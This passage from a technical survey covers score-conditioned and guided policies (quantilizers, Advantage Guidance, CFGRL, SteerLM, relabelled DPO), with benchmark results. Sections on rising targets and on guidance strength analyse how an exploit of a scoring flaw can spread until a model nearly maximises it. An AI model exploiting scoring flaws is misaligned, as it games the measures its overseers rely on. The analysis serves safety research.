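MIRI notes that the result depends strongly on the choice of base distribution, since a quantilizer inherits caution from a base of careful people's actions but not from a base of random ones. Taylor also shows that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. If a system picks from the top 10% at each of ten decisions, a particular sequence of actions can become $10^{10}$ times as likely as under the base distribution. Picking once from the top 10% of complete sequences limits the factor to 10, so asking for a high score once for a whole answer gives a much stronger guarantee than asking at every token.

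### Targets that rise with new data

A model that imitates the best human attempts cannot do much better than those people. Marks therefore considers letting the model add its own attempts to the training data, and describes three ways to set the target. A fixed target stays at a score the developer would be happy with. A percentile target is set at, say, the top 5% of recorded scores, and rises as the scores improve. An exponential target gives exponentially more weight to higher scores, so an output with an extreme score can become likely even if it was very rare. Marks prefers the percentile target and is more nervous about the exponential one, which behaves more like a maximiser.

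Rising targets weaken the safety argument, because the base distribution no longer consists only of human behaviour. Marks acknowledges that a model that trains on its own attempts for long enough could come to treat broken vases or exploited scoring errors as normal. But he expects such behaviour to spread slowly, which would give people time to notice and intervene.

A commenter on the post disagreed. Suppose scores have averaged 100 with a standard deviation of 15, and then one episode earns 10,000 because of a flaw in the scoring. The commenter argued that a capable model would learn from this one episode that much higher scores are possible, raise its estimate of a top-5% score, and immediately start exploiting the flaw.

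Marks replied that the system calculates its target from a store of past episodes and trains the model to imitate the episodes that met the target. If the store holds 10,000 episodes, the top 5% contains 500, and only one of those used the exploit. A model that always used the exploit would predict the other 499 badly. This argument seems right for a model that has fitted its data. The single outlier also hardly changes the 95th percentile.

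But the exploit may still spread fast, because the quantilizer's factor of 20 applies again in each round. Suppose the model learns perfectly, the exploit always beats ordinary play, and each round replaces the whole store with 10,000 new episodes. In the first round, the model uses the exploit in 0.2% of its episodes, or 20 times, which makes up 4% of the top 500. The second round then contains 400 exploits, which make up 80% of its top 500. In the third round, every episode in the top 500 uses the exploit.

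Marks suggests keeping a fixed share of human episodes in the data, for example half. In the same calculation, this reduces the factor from 20 to 10, and the model's use of the exploit rises from 0.2% to 2%, 20% and then 100%. The human episodes slow the spread but cannot stop it, because they never reach the top 5% once there are enough exploits to fill it. The same rule lets any genuinely better strategy spread, which is how the model can improve on people.

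The commenter also worried that an exploit might let the model hit any requested score exactly, which would make the exploit the most reliable way to meet even a modest target. Marks answered that the model learns to imitate the episodes that earned a score and does not search for the surest way to earn it. The Bayes formula supports part of each view. It multiplies an action's frequency in the data by a factor that is largest when the action guarantees the target, but an exploit that nobody has used has a frequency of zero, so its probability stays at zero.

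A trained model can behave unpredictably in unfamiliar situations, which Marks agrees is still a problem. A robot that has only seen people keep well away from a vase has no examples of what to do after drifting too close. He also notes that harmful behaviour may differ only slightly from good behaviour, in which case small errors of imitation could suddenly produce it. He proposes that people rate the model's attempts during training, so that the first uses of an exploit receive low scores and never enter the top 5%. This works only if the raters recognise the exploit while it is still rare.

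## Matching a requested score and maximising it

The argument for requesting a regularly attained score depends on the model producing outputs like those that received that score. In practice, changing the requested score may barely change a trained model's outputs. Even a model that responds perfectly only matches the requested score, whereas someone who requests a high score usually wants the best output available. This difference between matching and maximising a score matters for guidance, a family of sampling methods that amplify the effect of a request.

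### Score tracking

Score tracking is how closely the achieved score follows the requested one. *Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number* measures it on the D4RL robots by requesting returns from the lowest to the highest on the scale, 100 points of return apart, with 30 episodes for each request. If $g_j$ is a requested score and $u_j$ the score achieved, both on the scale where 100 is expert performance, the tracking error over $n$ requests is

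$$M = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(u_j - g_j)^2}\,.$$

Some imaginary policies show how to read this number. If the requests run evenly from 0 to 100, the errors are:

| Policy | Tracking error |
|---|---|
| Follows every request exactly | 0 |
| Follows requests up to 50, then levels off | 20.4 |
| Always scores 50 | 28.9 |
| Always scores 100 | 57.7 |

The Decision Transformer's error was 29.2 on the medium-quality HalfCheetah data and 30.9 on the HalfCheetah training history. A policy that ignored the request altogether and always earned a middling score would do about as well. Across all nine datasets, the averages were:

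| Method | Average score when asked for a high return | Average tracking error |
|---|---|---|
| Decision Transformer | 76.2 | 21.4 |
| Return-Aligned Decision Transformer | – | 18.6 |
| QT | 89.8 | 34.2 |
| QCS | 90.3 | 32.8 |
| Q-Align DT | 95.2 | 9.0 |

Tanaka and colleagues' Return-Aligned Decision Transformer (2025) adds an attention layer to every transformer block to make the model more sensitive to the requested return. It tracked requests better than the ordinary Decision Transformer on eight of the nine datasets, but its error on the HalfCheetah training history was 50.2. These measurements come from the developers of Q-Align DT, a competing method that adds a value-based penalty to return conditioning. Removing a small convolution layer from Q-Align DT's network raised its tracking error by 2 to 5 points but hardly changed its best scores, so the usual benchmark can miss a decline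 in a model's ability to follow requests.

QT and QCS, two of the 2024 methods that train the policy directly on estimated values, easily outscore the Decision Transformer when the requested score is high. But they also tend to score high when the requested score is low, so their scores match the requested ones least closely. This doesn't matter to someone who only wants the highest score.

Tracking is useful when the target score is not the highest possible. In another test, the researchers had models trained on HalfCheetah data run at various set speeds, controlling them only through the requested return. Faster running had earned more in training, so a lower request should produce a slower run. Q-Align DT scored −142 on average and the Decision Transformer −765, where higher is better. A method trained on the speed task itself scored −188 without example runs to imitate and −39 with them.

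Tracking error doesn't show whether a model is ignoring the request or has reached its limit. The policy that levels off at 50 may be scoring as high as its data allow, yet its error of 20.4 is close to the Decision Transformer's average. The Decision Transformer's flat response in the target sweeps of Nguyen and colleagues is also ambiguous, since the model could be robust or could be ignoring the target. Requests within the range of the data can help tell these explanations apart, because a model that uses the requested score should respond to them.

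### Why training can leave the number unused

A network can ignore the score with little increase in its training loss. With exact probabilities, the label can lower the average loss by at most the mutual information between the action and the score in a given state, which is often small. In the example of the thousand answers, suppose the label records only whether an answer received an 8. A model that ignores the label and always gives stepwise answers a probability of 20% has an average loss of 0.500 nats, compared with 0.483 for a model that uses the label perfectly.

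The difference in loss is less than 4%, although using the label would raise the chance of an 8 from 2.8% to 7.4%. The difference is small because the loss is an average over all 1,000 answers, and the label changes the prediction a great deal for the 28 that scored 8 but hardly at all for the other 972.

Robot data add a further difficulty. *Reinforcement Learning via Advantage Guidance* (Zhou and Levine, 2026) points out that when states are continuous, a dataset usually contains only one action for each state. The network is therefore rarely trained on two actions with different advantages in the same state, and has to generalise from other states how the action should change with the requested advantage.

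They tested whether the network ignored its labels in the advantage-conditioned method of Kumar and colleagues, using 20 simulated manipulation tasks from the OGBench benchmark. They compared the gradient of the training loss when the network received the true advantage with the gradient when it received a random one. The two gradients pointed in almost the same direction, so training adjusted the network in nearly the same way whether or not the labels were right.

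Raising the requested advantage for a state from the 10th to the 90th percentile, with the sampling noise fixed, moved the policy's actions less than half as much, in squared distance, as drawing new noise did. Requests between 0.5 and 3 standard deviations above the mean all produced essentially the same success rate.

Kumar and colleagues fed the target score into every layer by multiplication to keep the network from ignoring it, and the version that Zhou and Levine tested did the same. Replacing the network with a transformer that had more than twice as many parameters made the actions vary more with the target, but the gradients still barely depended on it and performance was slightly worse. A larger or more flexible network is therefore not enough when using the target does so little to reduce the loss.

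### Two ways to weight three actions

Now suppose that the model follows its label perfectly. Let the label be an action's advantage plus some random noise, $y = A(s,a) + \text{noise}$, where the noise is normally distributed with variance $\sigma^2$. By Bayes' rule, the policy conditioned on a requested advantage $y$ is

$$\pi(a \mid s, y) \;\propto\; \beta(a \mid s)\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{(y - A(s,a))^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

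The exponential is largest when the action's advantage equals the request and decreases equally on both sides, so an action whose advantage is one point above the request loses as much weight as one whose advantage is one point below.

A maximiser should always prefer the better action. To keep it close to the data, reinforcement learning methods often subtract a penalty for departing from the behaviour policy, a softer version of a trust region:

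$$\max_\pi\ \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\,A(s,a) \;-\; \lambda \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\log\frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\beta(a \mid s)} .$$

The solution follows from setting the derivative with respect to each $\pi(a \mid s)$ equal to a constant, because the probabilities must sum to 1. This makes $A - \lambda\log(\pi/\beta)$ the same for every action, and therefore

$$\pi^*(a \mid s) \;\propto\; \beta(a \mid s)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{A(s,a)}{\lambda}\right).$$

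This is exponential tilting. Suppose the behaviour policy chooses equally often among three actions with advantages of 0, 1 and 2. (Strictly, advantages average to zero, but subtracting 1 from all three and from the request would change nothing.) With $\sigma = 1$, $\lambda = 1$ and a request for 1, the weights are:

| Advantage | Weight when matching 1 | Probability | Weight when tilting | Probability |
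|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.61 | 27% | 1 | 9% |
| 1 | 1 | 45% | 2.7 | 24% |
| 2 | 0.61 | 27% | 7.4 | 67% |
| Average advantage | | 1.00 | | 1.58 |

The matching policy averages exactly 1, as requested. The behaviour policy already averaged 1, so requesting that score made the results more consistent without raising their average.

Asking for a higher score helps if the model is exact. Up to a constant factor, the matching weight equals $\exp(yA/\sigma^2 - A^2/2\sigma^2)$. When $y$ is large, the term containing $y$ dominates and the weight behaves like tilting. Asked for a score of 10, an exact model would choose the best of the three actions more than 99.9% of the time. But probably no training example is labelled 10, so a real network would have to extrapolate.

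### Classifier-free guidance

Many recent robot policies generate actions as diffusion models generate images, and at each denoising step a network predicts the direction in which to change the noisy action. Classifier-free guidance, which Ho and Salimans introduced for diffusion models in 2022, combines two such predictions. During training, developers hide the label on a fraction of the examples, often about 10%, so that one network learns to work both with and without it. During sampling, the action moves in the direction

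$$v_{\text{without}} + w\,\big(v_{\text{with}} - v_{\text{without}}\big).$$

The number $w$ is the guidance strength. At 0 the model imitates its data, at 1 it conditions on the label in the ordinary way, and above 1 it exaggerates the difference that the label makes. If the predictions are exact, and if we ignore an approximation in the intermediate steps, the resulting policy is

$$\pi_w(a \mid s) \;\propto\; \beta(a \mid s)\left(\frac{P_\beta(a \mid s, g)}{\beta(a \mid s)}\right)^{w} \;\propto\; \beta(a \mid s)\,P_\beta(g \mid s,a)^{w} .$$

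For whole numbers, $P_\beta(g \mid s,a)^w$ is the chance of reaching the target $w$ times in a row if we could repeat the action with fresh luck each time. Guidance at strength 2 therefore selects actions as if every example had needed to succeed twice. In the thousand answers, a request for an 8 gives:

| Guidance strength | Share of stepwise answers | Chance of an 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 2.8% |
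| 1 | 71% | 7.4% |
| 2 | 96% | 9.7% |
| 3 | 99.6% | 10.0% |

Guidance thus addresses the weakness of exact conditioning, which barely changed the policy in Russo's two-lever example. The levers were so similar, however, that even with a guidance strength of 100, the policy would select the better one only 88% of the time.

Guidance strengthens the model's conditioning on the requested event, whatever that event is. When the requested advantage is exactly 1, a guidance strength of 4 raises the probability of the middle action in the earlier example from 45% to 79%, and the average advantage stays at 1. Zhou and Levine derive this result for continuous advantages in general. Stronger guidance towards a number matches that number more precisely, but also penalises better actions more heavily.

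### When guidance improves the policy

Frans, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Guidance Is a Controllable Policy Improvement Operator*, identify a condition under which guidance cannot make the policy worse than its data. Their method is called CFGRL. Suppose a new policy multiplies the behaviour policy's probabilities by some function $f$ of the advantage and rescales them:

$$\pi(a \mid s) \;\propto\; \beta(a \mid s)\,f\big(A(s,a)\big).$$

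If $f$ is bounded, never negative, and never falls as the advantage rises, their Theorem 1 states that the new policy's expected return is at least that of the behaviour policy. The proof rests on Chebyshev's sum inequality, by which two quantities that rise together have a non-negative covariance. Under the behaviour policy,

$$\mathbb E[A\,f(A)] \;\ge\; \mathbb E[A]\;\mathbb E[f(A)] \;=\; 0,$$

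because advantages average to zero. The new policy's actions are therefore at least as good as the old policy's on average in every state. A standard result in reinforcement learning, the policy improvement theorem, extends this from single actions to the whole episode.

If $f$ satisfies the conditions, so does $f^w$ for any strength $w \ge 0$, so the guarantee holds at every strength. For a single choice, the average advantage never falls as $w$ rises. Over many steps, the theorem compares the guided policy only with the original data, so it does not imply that a strength of 3 performs better than a strength of 1.

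With a success-or-failure label, a request for success satisfies the theorem's condition, because the chance of success rises with the advantage by definition. A request to match an advantage of 1 does not, because its bell-shaped weight rises and then falls as the advantage increases. When the choice is between a sure score of 0.9 and a one in ten chance of 1, a request for exactly 1 puts all the weight on the gamble, which has the lower advantage, and no guidance strength can correct that.

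### Experiments with CFGRL

The clearest test of guidance strength used goals instead of returns as labels. The chance of reaching a goal after an action rises with that action's value, as the theorem requires. An ordinary goal-conditioned imitator corresponds to a strength of 1, so Frans and colleagues could train the same kind of network and change only the sampling. They fixed the strength at 3 for all tasks.

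Guidance raised the average success rate over 24 simulated tasks from 16.6% to 22.2%. It helped on 17 tasks, hurt on 3 and made no difference on 4, mostly puzzles that neither policy could solve. In one large maze, success rose from 4% to 30%. In policies with two levels, where one network chooses intermediate goals and another tries to reach them, guiding both levels raised the average success rate over 17 tasks from 27.9% to 40.6%. None of this required estimating the value of any action.

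For tasks with an ordinary reward, the researchers first learned a value function and labelled each recorded action "yes" if its estimated advantage was at least zero. They compared CFGRL with up to four other ways of turning the same value function into a policy. CFGRL had the highest or joint-highest average on 13 of 17 tasks. The margins are uncertain because each result came from four random seeds, and the researchers chose the guidance strength for each task from five values between 1 and 3.

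In these experiments, the action alone determines the yes/no label, so $f(A)$ is either 0 or 1 and raising it to a positive power changes nothing. In theory, the ideal policy therefore removes every action with a negative advantage and is the same at every positive strength. Frans and colleagues point this out, but report that changing the strength still improved performance in practice.

A likely reason is that a trained network blurs the boundary between the two labels. It may assign a slightly bad action some chance of a "yes", and stronger guidance would then reduce the probability of that action further. If so, part of the benefit of guidance comes from correcting a badly learned condition, and the theorem does not determine how much correction is right.

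Stronger guidance generally helped in their goal-reaching tasks, but on some of them performance fell again beyond a certain strength, which they attribute to the policy moving too far from the data. The best strength also varies between benchmarks. When Zhou and Levine tuned CFGRL for their own comparison, it was 2 or 3 on OGBench, where the data come from scripted robots pursuing random goals, and between 5 and 15 on OCBench, where the data resemble human demonstrations. The highest strength they tried was 15.

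### Contrasting a high label with a low one

Advantage Guidance, the method of Zhou and Levine, keeps the numerical advantage but turns matching into maximising. Instead of comparing a prediction with the label and one without it, the method compares predictions for a high label $y_+$ and a low label $y_-$:

$$v_{\text{without}} + w\,\big(v(y_+) - v(y_-)\big).$$

In the expression for the matching weight, $\exp(yA/\sigma^2 - A^2/2\sigma^2)$, the term $A^2$ causes the penalty for exceeding the request. That term does not contain $y$. Dividing the weight for the high label by the weight for the low one removes it and leaves

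$$\pi(a \mid s) \;\propto\; \beta(a \mid s)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{w\,(y_+ - y_-)}{\sigma^2}\,A(s,a)\right),$$

which is exponential tilting with $\lambda = \sigma^2/\big(w(y_+ - y_-)\big)$. The three actions show the cancellation, with $\sigma = 1$, $w = 1$ and labels of 1 and 0:

| Advantage | Weight for label 1 | Weight for label 0 | Ratio, rescaled to start at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.61 | 1 | 1 |
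| 1 | 1 | 0.61 | 2.7 |
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.14 | 7.4 |

The action with an advantage of 2 receives the most weight, even though neither label is 2. This action is unlikely to have a label of 1, but it is far less likely to have a label of 0. Both labels can therefore be values that occur often in training. In the experiments, they are one standard deviation above and below the average for the state.

The contrast works only if the network responds to its label, so Zhou and Levine also change the training. One network learns to predict actions without a label, and another learns only the correction that the label requires. Because the first network already accounts for whatever the state can predict, the second can reduce the loss further only by using the label. They also add seven "imagined" actions for every recorded one, so that the network trains on several actions of differing quality in the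 same state. These actions come from the label-free policy and are labelled with advantages from the learned value function, so errors in that function become errors in the labels.

With both changes, varying the requested advantage changed the actions more than varying the noise did, and the achieved advantages closely followed the requested ones. Each change also helped on its own, but less than the two together.

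### Results on 26 tasks

The full method's success rates, averaged within each group of tasks over ten random seeds, were:

| Tasks | EDP | Ordinary advantage conditioning | CFGRL | Advantage Guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One cube (5) | 99.0 | 91.8 | 84.9 | 94.9 |
| Two cubes (5) | 5.8 | 2.5 | 1.2 | 7.9 |
| Scene (5) | 73.8 | 91.5 | 92.9 | 86.0 |
| Puzzle (5) | 63.8 | 2.9 | 1.5 | 79.3 |
| One block (1) | 79.5 | 73.5 | 77.9 | 95.9 |
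| Two blocks (2) | 84.0 | 61.8 | 76.5 | 91.4 |
| Chamber (3) | 54.6 | 46.3 | 61.8 | 73.3 |
| All 26 | 62.4 | 49.2 | 50.7 | 70.7 |

The first four groups are from OGBench and the last three from OCBench. EDP trains a policy directly to raise its estimated value. All four methods used the same value function, so the comparison concerns how each turns value estimates into actions.

Advantage Guidance has the best overall average, but about two thirds of its lead over ordinary advantage conditioning comes from the puzzle tasks. It is not the best method on the one-cube tasks or the scene tasks. Ordinary conditioning scored higher on the scene tasks, so a policy that barely responds to its label can still do well where imitation is nearly good enough.

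To separate the effect of the contrast from that of the improved training, the researchers sampled from the same trained model using the contrast, ordinary classifier-free guidance and a plain request for a high advantage. All three performed similarly on OGBench, so choosing between matching and maximising made little difference on 20 of the 26 tasks once the model followed its label. As the formula for the three actions suggests, a high enough request has nearly the same effect as maximising.

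On OCBench, the contrast did significantly better. Most recorded actions there are close to optimal and the data cover few alternatives, so a request for a high advantage soon falls outside the training distribution. When the requested advantage was large, plain requests caused a sharp drop in performance on all the OCBench tasks and on the OGBench puzzle.

The results support the sampling method better than they support the exact formula. On OGBench, $\sigma$ was 0.1, the labels were 1 and −1, and the strength was at least 1. According to the formula, these settings multiply an action's relative probability by at least $e^{200}$ for each standard deviation of advantage. A network is unlikely to have learned a distinction that sharp. Zhou and Levine also found that the method works with $\sigma = 0$, which their derivation excludes. They acknowledge that applying the formula to half-finished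 actions is an approximation.

Best-of-$N$ sampling, a much simpler alternative, is also competitive. It draws several actions from an ordinary imitation policy and keeps the one with the highest estimated value. With enough samples, it slightly outperformed Advantage Guidance on OGBench but used much more compute. It did worse than Advantage Guidance on OCBench.

### Rewarding trade-offs between properties

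A user may know how to score an output without knowing which combination of properties would score best. A chemist, for example, may accept a heavier molecule if it dissolves more easily. In *Reward Weighted Classifier-Free Guidance as Policy Improvement in Autoregressive Models*, Peysakhovich and Berman (2026) extend the contrast between labels to this case. They trained a small language model to write molecules as strings of text, given any subset of 25 properties.

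The RCFG method draws up to 64 sets of properties from real molecules and scores each set with the user's reward function. At every token, it computes how much each set would change the model's prediction. It then adds these changes, with positive weights for sets that score above average and negative weights for those below. The user can change the reward function without retraining the model, but each token requires a separate calculation for every set.

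The researchers tested 24 reward functions and rescaled the results so that 0 is the unguided model's average and 1 is the reward for the best-scoring combination of properties they could identify by inspection. RCFG averaged 0.56. Directly requesting the best combination averaged 0.73, and reinforcement learning on each reward function averaged 0.76 after 2,000 steps. The reinforcement learning average includes a score of 2.84 on one function, where training had produced molecules very unlike any in the data. The median for reinforcement learning was 0.59, close to RCFG's average.

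Requesting the best combination directly is therefore the better method when that combination is known and common. It scored lower than RCFG on four functions whose best combinations are rare because they pair a high value of one property with a low value of another, when the two usually rise together. On one of these functions, the direct request scored −0.14, worse than no request, and RCFG scored 0.59. In effect, the direct request set an unseen target, while RCFG combined requests that the data supported.

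### Robots with yes/no advantage labels

Physical Intelligence, a robotics company, used advantage labels in 2025 to train π\*0.6, a model that turns camera images and written instructions into robot movements. Its training recipe, RECAP, estimates the advantage of actions in the robot's own attempts and in human corrections, then trains the model to imitate those actions with the advantage as an extra input. *ROVE* (2026), by researchers at XPENG Robotics and several universities, applies a similar recipe to a humanoid robot with dexterous hands. Such a robot is hard to control remotely, so even human corrections are often clumsy, and ROVE does not assume they are good examples.

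*ROVE* labels an action "positive" if its estimated advantage is above the 70th percentile and "negative" otherwise, and adds the label to the written instruction. To choose an action, the robot uses guidance to steer from the prediction made with the negative label towards the one made with the positive label. Over three rounds of collecting data and retraining, success rose from 45% to 80% at erasing marks from a whiteboard (9 to 16 of 20 trials) and from 56.7% to 86.7% at putting bread into a toaster (17 to 26 of 30).

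These gains reflect new data and better value estimates as well as guidance, and the experiments do not separate the three effects. The labels clearly matter, since success on one version of the whiteboard task fell from 65% to 50% when the developers changed the reward so that it mixed an operator's first hesitant movements with the recovery that followed. In *Value as Memory*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026) also combine a yes/no advantage label with guidance on real robots. They report average gains of about 30 percentage points, but attribute them to showing the policy its recent value estimates and to training during deployment, so their results are not evidence for guidance itself.

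### Guidance strength as a hidden target

Guidance avoids one form of the unseen-target problem. The labels in Advantage Guidance and the property sets in RCFG lie within the training data, so the network never receives an input, such as "10", that it was not trained to handle. The OCBench results and the four difficult molecule functions suggest that this helps.

But raising the strength has much the same effect as asking for a rarer event. A strength of $w$ conditions on $w$ successes in a row. In the thousand answers, the coverage of that event falls from 2.8% at a strength of 1 to 0.21% at 2 and 0.02% at 3. No example in the data is labelled with three successes in a row, so the model constructs the answer by amplifying the difference between two learned predictions. Any error in that difference grows in proportion to the strength.

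Guidance also removes the limit on how much more likely an action can become. Ordinary conditioning multiplies a probability by at most 1 divided by the coverage, and this limit was the basis of the quantilizer's safety guarantee. Suppose one output in 10,000 exploits a flaw in the scoring and always gets a top mark, while every other output has a 5% chance of one. A request for a top mark then gives:

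| Guidance strength | Share of outputs that use the exploit |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% |
| 1 | 0.2% |
| 2 | 4% |
| 3 | 44% |
| 4 | 94% |

At a strength of 1, the exploit becomes 20 times as common, which is the most that conditioning allows. By a strength of 4, the model is close to a maximiser, even though the user made the same modest request each time.

Developers can adjust the guidance strength after training, but as with a target score, they have to run the policy to find out when results get worse. Zhou and Levine chose their strengths by running the policies in the simulated tasks, and they report that too high a strength usually reduces performance. Guidance therefore extrapolates by increasing the strength rather than changing the label. It starts from a well-supported point, but there is no obvious strength at which to stop.

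Peysakhovich and Berman also limit the outputs. At each step, RCFG can select only from the most likely tokens that together make up 95% of the unguided model's probability. With this restriction, strengths of 2, 4 and 8 gave almost the same rewards. They did not test those strengths without the restriction, so it is unclear how much of this stability comes from it. Even with the restriction, a sequence of individually likely tokens can be very unlikely as a whole.

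## Score requests to language models

What a high score means in a request to a language model depends on how the model was trained. If developers trained it on texts with score labels, the number refers to marks from a known scorer, and the Bayes formula describes what an exact model would write. If a user types "write a 10 out of 10 answer" to an ordinary model, the phrase takes its meaning from the text that tended to surround such phrases in training. That text includes product reviews, school reports and advertising as well as careful writing, and no scorer attached the phrase to the best answers in it.

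### Good and bad markers in pretraining

Pretraining is the long first stage in which a language model learns to predict large amounts of text. Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, added score labels at this stage. They split each document into sentences (or lines, for computer code) and scored each one automatically. If the score reached a threshold, they put a special "good" token in front of the sentence, and otherwise a "bad" one. The model then learned to predict the marked text in the usual way, by maximising

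$$\log \pi(c^1, x^1, c^2, x^2, \dots),$$

where $x^i$ is a sentence and $c^i$ its marker. To request good text, the user starts the model off with the "good" marker. With only two labels, this is the success conditioning that Russo analyses, and no higher score exists to ask for.

The researchers trained small models of 124 million parameters on 3.3 billion tokens and used separate scorers for offensive language, personal information and violations of Python's style rules. The average toxicity score of 4,096 samples was 0.0141 after ordinary pretraining and 0.0011, about 92% lower, after training with markers. The same scorer labelled the training text and graded the samples, so any mistakes it makes consistently would not show up in this figure.

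Korbak and colleagues also tried top-fraction imitation, discarding the documents with low average scores and repeating the rest until the model had seen the same number of tokens. This gave better scores on Python style. But they also measured how far each model's predictions were from those of GPT-3, a much more capable model. Markers were the only method never beaten on both measures at once in any of the three tasks. Labels on sentences worked much better than labels on whole documents. Introducing the markers only in a later, shorter stage of training reduced toxicity much less.

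### SteerLM

Dong, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *SteerLM*, replaced the two markers with a line of numbers such as "quality:6,toxicity:0,humor:9". Their method has four steps:

1. A language model learns to predict seven attributes of an answer, each on a scale from 0 to 9, from human ratings of about 49,000 conversations.
2. This predictor labels the training conversations, including some 349,000 that had no such ratings. Using predicted labels also evens out differences between strict and lenient raters.
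3. A second model learns to write the answers, given the prompts and labels.
4. The second model answers the training prompts again with a requested quality of 9, the predictor labels these new answers, and the model trains on them.

The third step uses the return-conditioned loss with several scores instead of one. The loss covers only the answer, so the model does not learn to predict the labels. NVIDIA's tutorial *Model Alignment by SteerLM Method* places the labels immediately before the answer.

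In the tests, Dong and colleagues requested a 9 for quality and helpfulness and a 0 for everything else. GPT-4 graded answers to 80 questions, and the total for their 43-billion-parameter model was 104.2% of the total for ChatGPT-3.5. A 30-billion-parameter LLaMA model with ordinary fine-tuning reached 93.2%. These models differ in size and pretraining, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of the labels.

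Wang, Dong and colleagues (2023) give a closer comparison in *HelpSteer*. They trained the same 70-billion-parameter model on the same conversations with and without labels, and requested the top value, now 4, for every desirable attribute. On MT Bench, where GPT-4 grades answers from 1 to 10, the model scored 6.29 without labels and 7.54 with them. With labels based only on the original dataset's ratings, it scored 6.9. The rest of the gain came from labels based on 37,000 new ratings of helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity.

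The labelled model's answers were also twice as long, which may have influenced GPT-4. However, length cannot explain why the labelled model's score rose from 0.493 to 0.561 on TruthfulQA, a test of how much probability a model gives to true answers from a fixed list. In a blind comparison, volunteers preferred its answers to those of Llama 2 Chat 57.5% of the time. These results don't show whether training on only the best-rated conversations would have done as well, since the unlabelled model imitated all the conversations.

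A model asked for certain attributes may not produce an answer that has them. *HelpSteer2* (2024) notes that the original SteerLM training does not explicitly enforce a match, and describes a second version that does. This version samples several answers from the trained model, then adjusts the model towards the distribution given by Bayes' rule, with the predictor supplying the probability of the requested attributes for each answer. SteerLM's results also depend on the implementation. In *Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback* (2024), the researchers' own version moved far from its starting model and wrote text with very high perplexity, meaning that a language model assigns it very low probability. Wang and colleagues instead found lower perplexity after training with labels than without.

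### Relabelling preference pairs

Much of the data for training language models consists of pairs of answers, one preferred to the other. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on such pairs without a separate reward model. Let $y_w$ be the preferred answer, $y_l$ the rejected one and $\pi_0$ the model before training. The loss for a pair is

$$\log\big(1 + e^{-km}\big), \qquad m = \log\frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_w \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_l \mid x)},$$

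where $k$ is a positive constant. The margin $m$ measures how much training has raised the preferred answer's probability relative to the rejected one's. The loss depends on which answer won, and not on how good either of them was.

*Reward-Augmented Data Enhances Direct Preference Alignment of LLMs* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes two problems with DPO. If one answer scored 9 and the other 8, DPO teaches the model to avoid the lower-scoring answer, although it is nearly as good. And if answers scoring 9 and 1 each beat an answer scoring 0, DPO treats both winners as equally worth learning.

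Their remedy is to add a target score to the prompt and use each pair twice. Given a target $g$, the reward for an answer with score $r$ is

$$R = -(g - r)^2 .$$

For the pair with scores of 9 and 8, this gives:

| Target in the prompt | Reward for the answer scored 9 | Reward for the answer scored 8 | Preferred answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0 | −1 | The 9 |
| 8 | −1 | 0 | The 8 |

The new dataset is twice as large, and ordinary DPO can train on it unchanged. The squared difference is smallest when a response's score matches the requested one, so a request for an 8 trains the model to avoid 9s. When using the model, the researchers always request a 10, the top of the scale, so matching the request also means getting the highest possible score.

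Relabelling also makes it costly to ignore the number. In ordinary score-conditioned training, using the label may barely reduce the loss. Here the two copies of a pair have opposite winners, so if the change in the model does not depend on the target, a margin of $m$ on one copy is a margin of $-m$ on the other. Their combined loss,

$$\log(1+e^{-km}) + \log(1+e^{km}),$$

is lowest at $m = 0$, where training began. The model can therefore improve on these pairs only by responding to the target.

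A third problem is that the best answers are rare. Zhang and colleagues argue that a model that has learned how answers with different scores differ can use those patterns to write an answer that scores 10, even if it has seen few such answers. This can work if better answers differ from worse ones only in degree, as in the earlier example of answers with more steps.

They also prove that the shortfall from the best policy shrinks in proportion to $N^{-1/2}$, where $N$ is the number of pairs, so four times as much data halves the bound. The theorem requires the data to cover the answers that the best policy would give, so it does not justify requesting a score that does not appear in the data. Its constant also grows exponentially with the range of the rewards. On a scale from 1 to 10, $R$ spans 81 points, which would make the constant around $10^{70}$, so the theorem is useful for the rate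 it gives but not as a practical guarantee.

### What the relabelling achieved

The experiments used UltraFeedback, a public set of preference pairs that GPT-4 had scored from 1 to 10. Scores of 10 were rare in it but not absent. The researchers trained five models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and tested them on AlpacaEval 2.0, where a strong language model compares each answer with a reference answer. The figures are percentages of comparisons won, after a correction for length:

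| Starting model | Before training | Ordinary DPO | DPO with relabelled pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 19.7 | 18.8 | 26.0 |
| Qwen2-7B | 20.9 | 21.5 | 31.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 24.8 | 28.7 | 31.2 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 49.2 | 50.7 | 59.3 |
| SPPO | 55.6 | 52.8 | 61.0 |

SPPO is a version of Gemma-2-9B that had already been trained on UltraFeedback. Further training on the same data with ordinary DPO made it worse, but training on the relabelled data improved it. Across the five models, relabelling beat ordinary DPO by an average of 7 percentage points.

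On six academic tests, including mathematics and science questions, the average gain over ordinary DPO was only about half a point, and Mistral-7B's score fell slightly. Relabelling seems to have improved how the models write answers far more than what they know or can work out. The main benchmarks also use judges like GPT-4, which had scored the training data, so the same preference could affect both the training labels and the benchmark scores. Longer answers do not explain the gains in every model. SPPO's answers became 65% longer than after ordinary DPO, but Qwen2-7B had the largest gain and its answers stayed the same length.

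A test with different requests helps to separate the effect of the number from the effect of the training. The results for Qwen2-7B were:

| Training | Score requested | Win rate, corrected for length | Win rate, uncorrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | None | 21.5% | 19.4% |
| Ordinary DPO | 10 | 24.4% | 20.8% |
| Relabelled pairs | 6 | 25.6% | 18.9% |
| Relabelled pairs | 8 | 28.7% | 25.6% |
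| Relabelled pairs | 10 | 31.2% | 27.6% |

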